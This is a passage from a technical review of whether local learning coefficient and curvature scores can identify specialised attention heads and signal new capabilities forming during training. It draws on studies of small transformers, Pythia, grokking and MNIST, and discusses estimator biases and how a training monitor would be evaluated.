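| Seed 2 | Induction head separated | Matches the labels | Current-token head grouped with another head |
| Seed 3 | Induction head separated | Does not match | Previous-token head separated, current-token head not |
| Seed 4 | Both induction heads separated | Matches the labels | Matches the labels |

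The layer 1 result is the strongest in the study. Two of these three runs had one induction head and the other had two, so random clusters of the right sizes would have been correct in all three about one time in 1,800. The layer 0 result is much less reliable.

Both results, however, depend on the whole curve. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads by their weight-refined LLCs without seeing how the scores changed during training. Heads that do similar jobs seem to develop in similar ways, but someone who has only the finished model cannot use this to classify a head.

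Ablation and the LLC also distinguished different heads. For much of training, head 0:0 had far higher ablation scores than the other multigram heads in its layer, while its LLC curve looked broadly like theirs. The ablation scores reflected a real difference, because partway through training the head spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text. By the end of training it had become an ordinary multigram head. The LLC curves separated the induction head 1:6 and the current-token head 0:5 more clearly than ablation did.

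### Low scores for rules, high scores for lists

In layer 1, the induction and bracket-matching heads, which follow short rules, ended with low scores, and the multigram heads, which memorise common sequences, ended with higher ones. Among the multigram heads, the score tended to rise with the number of different multigrams a head had learned.

This fits the view of the LLC as a measure of how much information the weights hold. But layer 1 has only six multigram heads, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 before it is clearly distinguishable from zero. The counting method may also exaggerate the pattern. For bracket heads, Wang and colleagues counted distinct pairs of opening and closing tokens. There are few such pairs, so bracket heads would get low counts almost whatever their weights contained. For n-gram heads, they counted distinct whole sequences, of which there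 are very many. However, a sequence had to occur at least twice among 1,000 tokens, which limits the n-gram count to 500 however many sequences the head has learned.

Even if the relationship is real, the score does not measure specialisation, because judging by the heads' labels, one with a narrow role can score either low or high. The low-scoring heads include both the widely used induction head 1:7 and the much narrower bracket head 1:5. Head 1:4 is in the high-scoring group, yet many of its sequences are typical of news articles, such as "Associated Press" and "spokeswoman".

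### Heads that divide up a list

A much simpler network shows another way low complexity and specialisation can be related. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the network has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote.

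The network learned to sort within a few hundred steps, with both heads at first copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads clearly specialised, dividing the numbers between them so that each copied its own ranges. During this stage the LLC of the whole model fell moderately, and Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the divided solution is simpler. The division also appeared without weight decay, but was weaker and noisier.

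Division of labour between the heads can't explain all of the fall in the two-head model's LLC, because the LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head. That decline coincided with the appearance of regular stripes in the matrix that describes what the head copies. Some of the fall in the two-head model could come from each head becoming more regular in a similar way.

The training data determined the heads' final roles. Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with large gaps between neighbouring numbers in sorted order, which reduced the average gap from about 4.7 to about 2.2. With this data, the heads first divided the numbers between them and later stopped doing so. One head came to copy every number, while the other made small negative corrections to its output, an arrangement known as copy suppression. Ablating the correcting head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly.

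The model with copy suppression had a considerably lower LLC than the model with divided ranges. The different sampler settings probably don't explain this, because the copy-suppression estimate used a weaker localisation strength (32 instead of 56) and a larger step size, both of which raise an estimate in the quadratic case. The lower score also didn't indicate a more general solution, because the copy-suppression model did considerably worse on lists with the original spacing than the other model did on closely spaced ones.

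When the gaps varied even less, one head's matrices shrank to orders of magnitude below the other's, and the remaining head did nearly all the sorting. So depending on the data, the final network could have two specialised heads, one dominant head with a corrector, or one working head and one nearly inactive head. Urdshals and Urdshals report the LLC only for whole models, so we can't tell from their results how the individual heads would have scored.

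### What a score can mean

These cases, together with the dead blocks and saturated attention patterns described earlier, give several explanations for any one score.

| Score | What the component may be | Example | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A simple rule used on many inputs | Induction head 1:7 | Ablation damage spread over many classes of text |
| Low | A simple rule with a narrow role | Bracket head 1:5 | Most of the damage in one class, such as closing brackets |
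| Low | A dead or nearly dead part | The weaker head in the sorting network | Almost no damage in any class, and a very small or constant output |
| Low | An important part that small weight changes barely affect | A head with saturated attention | Large ablation damage despite the low score |
| High | A memorised list | Multigram head 1:0 | Many unrelated sequences among the damaged tokens, with little effect on new combinations |
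| High | Several jobs, or one complicated job used widely | None established in this model | Damage spread over classes, including text the model cannot have memorised |
| High | Structure that the task does not need | An MLP block trained with plain SGD | A lower score after training with another optimiser, at equal accuracy |

The first four rows have the same score and differ mainly in how much damage ablation causes and where it occurs. Anyone using a low score to find specialised heads therefore has to do the ablations anyway. The score could still help decide which heads to examine first, but only if specialised heads are more common at one end of the ranking, and sixteen heads are too few to establish that.

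### Comparing scores on different data

Changing the data gives information about specialisation that the level of a score cannot. Suppose a component has one direction that affects the loss, with curvature h_c on text of class c, and class c makes up a share p_c of the training tokens. Its average curvature is h = Σ p_k·h_k. When the curvatures are far below γ/(nβ), the estimated LLC is proportional to curvature, so

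score on class c ÷ score on the training mix = h_c/h = (p_c·h_c/Σ p_k·h_k) ÷ p_c.

The right-hand side is the class's share of the total curvature divided by its share of the tokens. The selectivity score makes the same comparison with ablation damage. Suppose the curvatures of the two invented heads from earlier follow the same proportions as their damage. Then both heads have the same score on the training mix, but on code head A's score is nine times as high, while head B's is unchanged.

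When Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with code from GitHub, the induction heads scored higher on code than on the Pile, and the layer 1 multigram heads scored lower. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical scores on the Pile at the end of training, but 1:6 scored significantly higher than 1:7 on code. This led to a new prediction that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition found in code.

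The researchers checked the prediction by looking at the passages where ablating each head did the most damage. For 1:6, more of these passages involved punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like ordinary language. This supports the prediction, and it is impressive that a difference in scores pointed to something nobody had been looking for. But the check compares selected examples, so it has the same weakness as the labels. A stronger test would ablate each head on large samples of code and prose and compare the total damage. Seeing the same split in other networks would also help, but only one of the three further runs developed two induction heads.

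### What the comparison has to correct for

The simple ratio holds only for small curvatures, because each direction's contribution to the estimate levels off at ½, which compresses the differences between datasets. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with curvature 0.9 on code and 0.1 on average gives a ratio of about 8, close to the true value of 9. If the curvatures are 90 and 10, the true value is still 9, but the estimated ratio is only about 1.6. An important head could therefore look less specialised than a weak head with the same curvature ratio.

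Some of the difference in scores between datasets also does not depend on the particular head. When Wang and colleagues measured the whole model on abstracts from different sciences, the curves over training looked like shifted copies of one another, with mathematics highest and economics lowest. If a dataset raises every head's score by half, they will all appear to specialise in it.

In the same kind of transformer, Baker and colleagues found that the pattern common to all heads explained 95.3% of the variance in susceptibilities in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1, leaving only a small remainder that could distinguish one head from another. The third-largest pattern included all three bracket heads and two others, but explained only 0.7% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.1% in layer 1.

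A reasonable correction is to divide each head's ratio by the median ratio for its layer. If a layer has three heads with ratios of 1.5, 1.5 and 3, the corrected values are 1, 1 and 2, and only the third head stands out. The corrected value only compares a head with others in its layer, so if most of them did specialise in code, the correction would hide it. The comparison between heads 1:6 and 1:7 needs less correction than most. The two heads are in the same layer, do the same general job and have nearly equal scores on the Pile, so a shift that affects all heads alike cannot make their ratios differ.

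A more awkward problem, mentioned earlier, is that the trained weights are usually not at a minimum of the loss on code. If the code loss has slope g and curvature h along some direction, the expected estimate in that direction is

½·nβh/p − ((nβg)²/p)·(1 − nβh/(2p)), with p = nβh + γ.

The first term is the usual quadratic formula. The second is always subtracted, because the sampler can move downhill and find weights that suit code better than the trained ones. With the same settings and a curvature of 1, a slope of 0.1 reduces the estimate from 0.065 to 0.029, and a slope of 0.5 makes it negative. A low score on code can therefore mean that the head is badly adjusted for code rather than irrelevant to it. Measuring the divergence from the trained model's own predictions on code, as Ji and colleagues did for bracket matching, removes the slope.

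Sampling noise also needs a baseline. Pairs of separate samples of the same kind of text should give a ratio of one, and the spread around one shows how large a difference between code and prose must be to exceed sampling noise.

### Larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the code comparison on Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million weights. In layer 2, the model's only previous-token head had a percentage difference between code and the Pile that was far from those of the other heads. In layer 3, the heads fell into two groups by the end of training, and those with higher relative scores on code were the induction heads, with head 3:2 as an exception. Standard tests of attention behaviour confirmed the identities of both kinds of head.

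This is good evidence that the comparison holds beyond one tiny network, particularly as Pythia also has MLP blocks. But the published curves cover only the two layers that contain these heads, so we can't tell how many heads with other functions would show differences just as large. This matters to anyone searching a model for induction heads this way.

Little other work tests head scores in larger models. Gordon and colleagues report that the structure they found with susceptibilities persists in larger Pythia models, but their clusters group tokens, so the results do not show whether a head's score identifies its role.

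### A circuit for multigrams

Wang and colleagues also used the data-refined LLC to find a circuit they had not known about. A single attention head can learn a simple multigram, but a more complicated multigram may need heads in both layers. The researchers suspected that learning the complicated multigrams would displace some of the simple ones. To look for signs of this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target when measuring each head of the two-layer model. A one-layer model can predict only fairly simple patterns, so a fall in a head's score should mean that the head holds less information about those patterns.

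The scores on this target began to fall relative to the ordinary scores around when the previous-token heads formed. The multigram heads in layer 0 had some of the largest relative falls, while those in layer 1 had much smaller ones. The large falls in layer 0 were surprising because ablation suggested that those heads handled multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that the layer 0 heads stopped handling some simple multigrams and began passing information to the multigram heads in layer 1.

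The falling scores may have another cause. As the two-layer model improves, its weights move further from any minimum of the loss against the one-layer model, and the resulting slope lowers the estimates. This could explain a general decline across all heads, but it less clearly explains why scores fell so much more for the multigram heads in layer 0 than for those in layer 1. The difference between the layers is therefore more informative than the general decline.

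Other methods supported the proposal. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mainly hurt predictions of words such as "transient" and "transformation", but by the end of training it hurt many of the same bracket patterns as ablating head 1:5. Responsibility for some sequences also moved between layers. Head 0:0 was responsible for phrases such as "years ago" at step 8,500, but by the end head 1:0 was. The weights also changed during the stage when the induction heads formed, as the multigram heads in layer 1 began to read more strongly from the outputs of those in layer 0.

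The most direct test was path patching. Wang and colleagues wrote artificial sentences containing brackets and measured the loss on the closing one. Ablating head 1:5 raised this loss sharply. They then mean-ablated the multigram heads in layer 0, but let the change reach the output only through 1:5. When the sentence had quotation marks nested inside parentheses, the loss rose from the point in training when they expected the heads to start working together. For simple parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training.

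This test is much better evidence than the scores alone, because it changes one connection and the predicted effect differs between two kinds of sentence. But it covers only one head in layer 1 and one family of patterns. For the other multigram heads, the evidence for a shared circuit is mainly the changes in their weights and the sequences that moved between layers.

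## Whether component scores can track capabilities forming in training

Wang and colleagues could group attention heads only by looking at each head's whole LLC curve after training had finished. Someone who wants to know during training whether a new capability is forming has only the curve up to that point.

A complexity score might help that person describe the stages of a finished run, detect a change while it is happening, or get a warning before the model's behaviour changes. Description is the easiest to show, because it can use the whole curve and needs only a rough match in time. Detection requires a rule that works on the checkpoints saved so far. A warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Most of the studies below show only that a score can describe a finished run.

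### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC of a whole two-layer language model throughout training, using the same kind of model that Wang and colleagues studied. They smoothed the LLC curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and put a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero, because they reasoned that a plateau marks a pause between two developments. This gave five stages, and they looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each.

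| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions came to match bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended more and more to the previous token, while the LLC fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and the model began to learn from context |
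| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

This is a convincing description. For example, the model's predictions were closest to the bigram statistics at almost exactly the first boundary, and runs with other random seeds divided in similar ways. But the researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for measurements that changed between them. With enough measurements, some would match almost any set of boundaries. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

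At least in this form, the method also can't detect a change as it happens. The smoothing uses later checkpoints, and a plateau between two stages is recognisable only once the curve starts moving again.

The study contains one early sign of the induction circuit. During the second stage, the heads that would later form it began to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But the sign came from measuring the connections between particular heads, and no one could have known from the LLC curve alone which heads to measure.

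### A change that the loss curve hid

The study's second model gives the best reason to track a score. It was a transformer with about 50,000 weights. Each sequence contained examples of a new random linear function, and the model had to predict the next value. In the first 1,000 training steps it learned to answer roughly zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to infer the function from the examples.

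Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the LLC fell markedly. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse at learning from the examples in sequences with unusually large inputs. The ordinary loss did not show this decline.

The researchers had to test large inputs to find out what had gone wrong, because the falling LLC didn't show it. They also found a plausible cause for part of the fall. Many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. This could happen without any loss of ability, so the falling LLC was a reason to investigate but didn't establish that the model had got worse.

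Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages in a whole model's LLC. This is a reason to track individual components instead, as Wang and colleagues later did, although doing so produces more curves to interpret.

### The earlier curvature version

Researchers tracked curvature through training before anyone estimated LLCs this way. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) found that the Fisher information of image classifiers rose quickly at the start of training and then fell. Temporary defects in the training images, such as blurring, could do lasting damage if they came early enough. Because the researchers introduced these defects themselves, this is stronger evidence than a match in timing alone. But it concerns when a network is vulnerable to bad data, not which capability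 is forming.

For language, Hoogland and colleagues cite *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), in which a masked language model's Fisher information spiked when attention heads that track syntax appeared. Catteau and colleagues report that the loss dropped sharply at the same time, so the spike may have added little to what the loss curve already showed.

### Timing in grokking experiments

Grokking is a better test because the training curves show little about how the capability forms. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly.

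In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, and it peaked before validation accuracy jumped. Of the results in these studies, that peak is the closest to an early warning that a network is about to generalise. The LLC then declined as the network generalised.

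The score is still some way from being a usable alarm for a coming jump in accuracy, because a peak can be identified only after the score starts to fall. Suppose the score peaks at step 10,000, researchers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the alarm requires three falls in a row. The alarm then comes at step 13,000, which is too late if accuracy jumps at step 12,000. The published curves are also averages over all 100 seeds, and a peak that is clear in the average may be hard to find in one noisy run.

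It is also unclear whether the warning requires the LLC. The trace of the Hessian peaked before the transition too, and the two measures diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that remained. This difference may be real, but it appears too late to help with a warning. They also found that the LLC closely mirrored the validation loss, so a forward pass on held-out data may provide much of the same information.

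A fixed LLC threshold wouldn't work either, because the final LLC rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. An alarm would have to compare each network's LLC with its earlier values.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, investigated whether the LLC could help explain how long grokking takes. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemistry, was that this time depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among those, the relationship was in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak.

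Even a strong fit could not have been used for forecasting, because the calculation needs the LLC after grokking as well as before it. The study measured the LLC only at those two points, so it also can't show whether the score or the test accuracy changed first. The other 332 networks could have shown how often a supposed warning sign appears when no transition follows, but the study computed no LLCs for them.

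Shirodkar counted the dead directions in one MLP block of a grokking transformer at four checkpoints across the transition, and found 188, 449, 542 and 562. The dead directions also lined up increasingly well with individual hidden units, while their order stayed at about 3, the value predicted from the activation function. These results clearly describe a network getting simpler as it generalises, but four checkpoints from one run are too few to measure a lead time.

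The count of dead units is also a flawed alarm for new capabilities. In the runs mentioned earlier, where a score based on dead units moved in the opposite direction to the sampled LLC, the number of dead units followed the weight-decay schedule. Changing the weight decay could therefore set off an alarm without any new capability forming.

### Slope at an unfinished checkpoint

A checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at a minimum, and the remaining slope of the loss lowers the LLC estimate, just as it can when a head is scored on code. This affects all LLC curves through training, in addition to the bias that exists even at a true minimum.

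In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai isolates this effect with a loss that has a slope and nothing else. Let x be the displacement from the trained weights w*, and let

L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x,

where g is the gradient. Every second derivative is zero. The localised distribution is proportional to

exp(−nβ·g·x − (γ/2)·‖x‖²).

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with mean −nβ·g/γ and variance 1/γ in every direction. The sampler therefore drifts downhill, and the average loss is lower than the loss at w* by nβ·‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives the usual estimate:

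λ̂ = −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ.

The estimate is negative, although a complexity can't be. With Wang and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30, γ = 200), a slope of 1 gives −4.5 and a slope of 0.5 gives −1.1. If the slope halves as training settles, the LLC curve rises by 3.4 with no change in curvature. Someone looking for new structure could easily mistake this rise for a capability forming.

Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the localisation is strong enough, but stable estimates can still be biased. When γ is large, curvature adds about nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian to the estimate, while the slope subtracts about (nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ. Both terms are proportional to 1/γ, so stronger localisation shrinks them without changing which is larger. With nβ = 30, the slope term is larger whenever ‖g‖² is more than a sixtieth of the trace. Lowering nβ would help, but it would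 also let the sampler accept weights with a much higher loss.

This problem should be milder in the grokking experiments. By the time those networks are close to generalising, they have long since fitted the training data, so the slope is probably small. The problem is most serious early in training, when a language model is learning its first capabilities.

### Using the variance instead

Cai builds on a different estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019. The gamma distribution behind the usual estimate has variance λ/(nβ)², so we can also estimate λ by multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)². Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so we can use this method without knowing the loss at the minimum.

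The slope still affects this estimate, however. For the purely linear loss, the variance is ‖g‖²/γ and the estimate is +(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, which is exactly the same size as the error in the usual estimate but has the opposite sign. A steep checkpoint with no curvature therefore gets an impossibly low complexity score from one method and a high score from the other. Computing both is a useful check because a large gap between them suggests that the weights are still on a slope.

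Localisation also lowers the variance estimate more than the usual one. For a direction with curvature h at a minimum, let f = nβ·h/(nβ·h + γ). The direction adds f/2 to the usual estimate and f²/2 to the variance estimate. At the same settings as before, a direction with curvature 1 should add 0.5 to each, but it adds 0.065 to the usual estimate and only 0.009 to the variance estimate.

The more practical difficulty is noise. Researchers usually measure the loss on a small batch of data, and part of the variance comes from which examples happen to be in the batch. Multiplying by (nβ)² magnifies this part too. Cai's correction works as follows:

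1. At each set of weights the sampler visits, measure the loss on N independent batches. Choose them separately from the batches that supply the sampler's gradients.
2. Average the N losses, and record their variance s².
3. Compute the variance of these averages across all the visited weights.
4. Subtract the mean of s²/N, then multiply by (nβ)².

On average, the result equals (nβ)² times the true variance of the loss over the weights the sampler visited. This holds even if the sampler hasn't converged, but then the visited weights may come from the wrong distribution.

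Cai tested the correction on the loss u², for which λ is known to be 1/2. Cai added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each measurement, set nβ to 10,000 and averaged 64 measurements at each point. This noise should add 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected one was 0.58, close to the 0.55 that this sampler should give at its finite step size.

### A trough in five image classifiers

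Cai then trained five small networks to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST and scored them after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Test loss | Usual LLC estimate | Uncorrected variance estimate | Corrected variance estimate | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
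| 40 | 0.094 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 0.075 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

The usual estimate was hugely negative at first and became positive only after about eight epochs. The linear calculation predicts negative values while the network's loss is still falling steeply.

The corrected variance fell to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 in all five runs, then rose 28–39% by epoch 100. The uncorrected variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run, so noise had hidden the reversal. When Cai repeated the measurement at four localisation widths, the early fall appeared in all 20 comparisons and the later rise in 19.

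The pattern is reproducible, but its meaning is unclear. Cai doesn't link the trough to any change in what the networks could do, and the test loss was lower at epoch 100 than at epoch 40. The slope also seems to contribute to the rise. After removing the loss variation that a linear approximation explains, Cai found a late rise in only 3 of the 20 comparisons, though he cautions that this calculation isn't a clean measure of curvature either.

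Moderate growth in the weights could also explain much of the late rise, because the experiment sets the localisation width relative to the size of each checkpoint's weights. At epoch 40, doubling the width raised the score from 180 to 463.

The correction also takes a lot of compute. Cai measured the loss at each visited set of weights on 512 batches of 64 images, or 32,768 images. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so using all of them would have taken less than twice as much compute and removed the batch noise. The correction makes more sense for language models, whose training data are too large to evaluate in full.

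### What an early signal could be

So far, the complexity scores have shown at most a possible warning, and nobody chose them because theory predicted they would change early. Catteau and colleagues' theory of attention heads suggests what a signal with that theoretical basis would look like, at least in a very simple model.

The model starts with attention weights close to zero, where the loss has a saddle point. The slope there is zero, but the loss curves downwards along the directions that lead to specialised heads. Let C be the size of the steepest such curvature, D the number of dimensions of each token and η the scale of the initial weights. A head's initial alignment with the hidden signal is about η/√D, and it grows in proportion to exp(C·time). The time it takes to reach a noticeable size is therefore about

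log(√D/η)/C.

With D = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the logarithm is 9.2. Specialisation takes about 9 units of time if C is 1, and about 18 if C is 0.5. Someone who measured C at the start could predict the transition long before the loss changed.

When the penalty on large weights is strong, the same curvature also determines roughly how much data the heads need to specialise. This suggests that some abrupt changes in training happen because the model has seen enough examples. Catteau and colleagues point out that other changes may come purely from how training moves through the weights, and these would have no such data threshold.

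The scores in this comparison are poorly suited to finding negative curvature. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are never negative, so an effective dimension computed from it would miss negative curvature. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with curvature −1 lowers the LLC estimate by 0.09, and if the curvature is below about −6.7, the localisation can no longer hold the sampler in place. But an ordinary slope also lowers the estimate, so the LLC can't separate the two causes. Estimating the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue would be a more direct test, and it needs only repeated Hessian-vector products. However, a large model may have many directions of negative curvature, and most of them may never lead to a specialised head.

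Differences between heads would be a less reliable sign, because in the intermediate phase described earlier the heads differ only in how they fit chance features of the training sample.

Variation between training runs might also show when a capability forms. Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes, with five runs at each size. Attention heads that matched the grammatical structure of sentences appeared quite suddenly once the dataset was large enough, and the runs differed more from one another near that point. The researchers suggest using this variation to locate transitions. This would require training several copies of the same model, which is practical for small experiments but not for the largest language models.

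### Larger models, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The Pythia results described earlier come from saved checkpoints of finished training runs, so they are better evidence about whether the scores can describe past training than about whether they can give warning during a run. Standard sampling in Pythia-1B drifted to weights that made different predictions, so a live monitor would also need to check the predictions of the sampled weights at every checkpoint.

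*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the analysis of stages to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Monitoring is more complicated in this setting because LLC estimates depend on the data, and the situations a model encounters change as its behaviour changes. Researchers would have to score every checkpoint on the same fixed set of situations to distinguish changes in the model from changes in its data.

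Fine-tuning may leave some measures with nothing to track. Shirodkar found no nearly dead hidden units in any of the 12 blocks of DINOv2, a vision transformer, after it was fine-tuned on everyday images. The flat directions he identified came from symmetries of the architecture, which are present whatever the network learns. He also expects few dead directions during ordinary language-model pretraining, so counting them looks more useful for small networks that simplify late in training than for the models that most need monitoring.

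### What a usable monitor must show

To measure lead time, researchers would have to fix the alarm rule and the definition of the new capability before looking at the results. In Lakkapragada's second experiment, on 60 tiny networks, the relationship between free energy and waiting time changed direction depending on the method used to decide when a transition had occurred. Lead time should run from when the alarm is raised, after any smoothing delay, to the first reliable change in behaviour. Sampler settings should also be fixed in advance. Hoogland and colleagues tuned theirs on the final checkpoints and then checked some earlier ones, but a monitor running during training could not be tuned this way because the final checkpoint would not exist yet.

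A test for false alarms needs runs in which the capability never forms, as well as runs in which engineers change the learning rate, weight decay or data. Tracking many components makes false alarms more likely. A monitor that scored 144 components at 1,000 checkpoints would produce 144,000 values. If one in 1,000 set off an alarm by chance, researchers would have 144 false alarms to investigate. Requiring several consecutive checkpoints to agree would reduce that number but shorten the lead time.

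**Compute per checkpoint.** Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU hours to score one run of their three-million-weight language model, but later runs took about two TPU hours each because they used fewer chains. Urdshals and colleagues needed 3.5 GPU hours for one estimate of the largest Pythia model, so 100 checkpoints would take 350 GPU hours. Scoring heads separately multiplies the work. A sensible design might compute a K-FAC score at every checkpoint and run the sampler only when that score changes, but it would miss any change that doesn't affect the K-FAC score.

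**Gain over simpler measures.** The score has to do better than the same alarm rule applied to the training loss, the validation loss, and the sizes of the gradient and the weights. The gradient comparison is especially important because the gradient can move the LLC estimate on its own. The score also has to compete with direct tests of the capability. For example, researchers can find out when a model learns to continue repeated sequences by testing it on such sequences at every checkpoint, which takes far less compute than the sampling used to estimate the LLC.

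The best argument for a complexity score is that it might reveal a capability for which nobody has written a test. Hoogland and colleagues emphasise this advantage, and their regression model's hidden loss of robustness is a real example. In a fair trial, one team would choose a set of capabilities and secretly test for them throughout several training runs, including some designed to prevent particular capabilities from forming. A second team would see only the complexity scores and record each alarm as it occurred, along with the component responsible. A third would do the same with only the loss and the gradient and weight sizes. If the complexity team gave earlier warnings with no more false alarms, the extra compute would have been useful.
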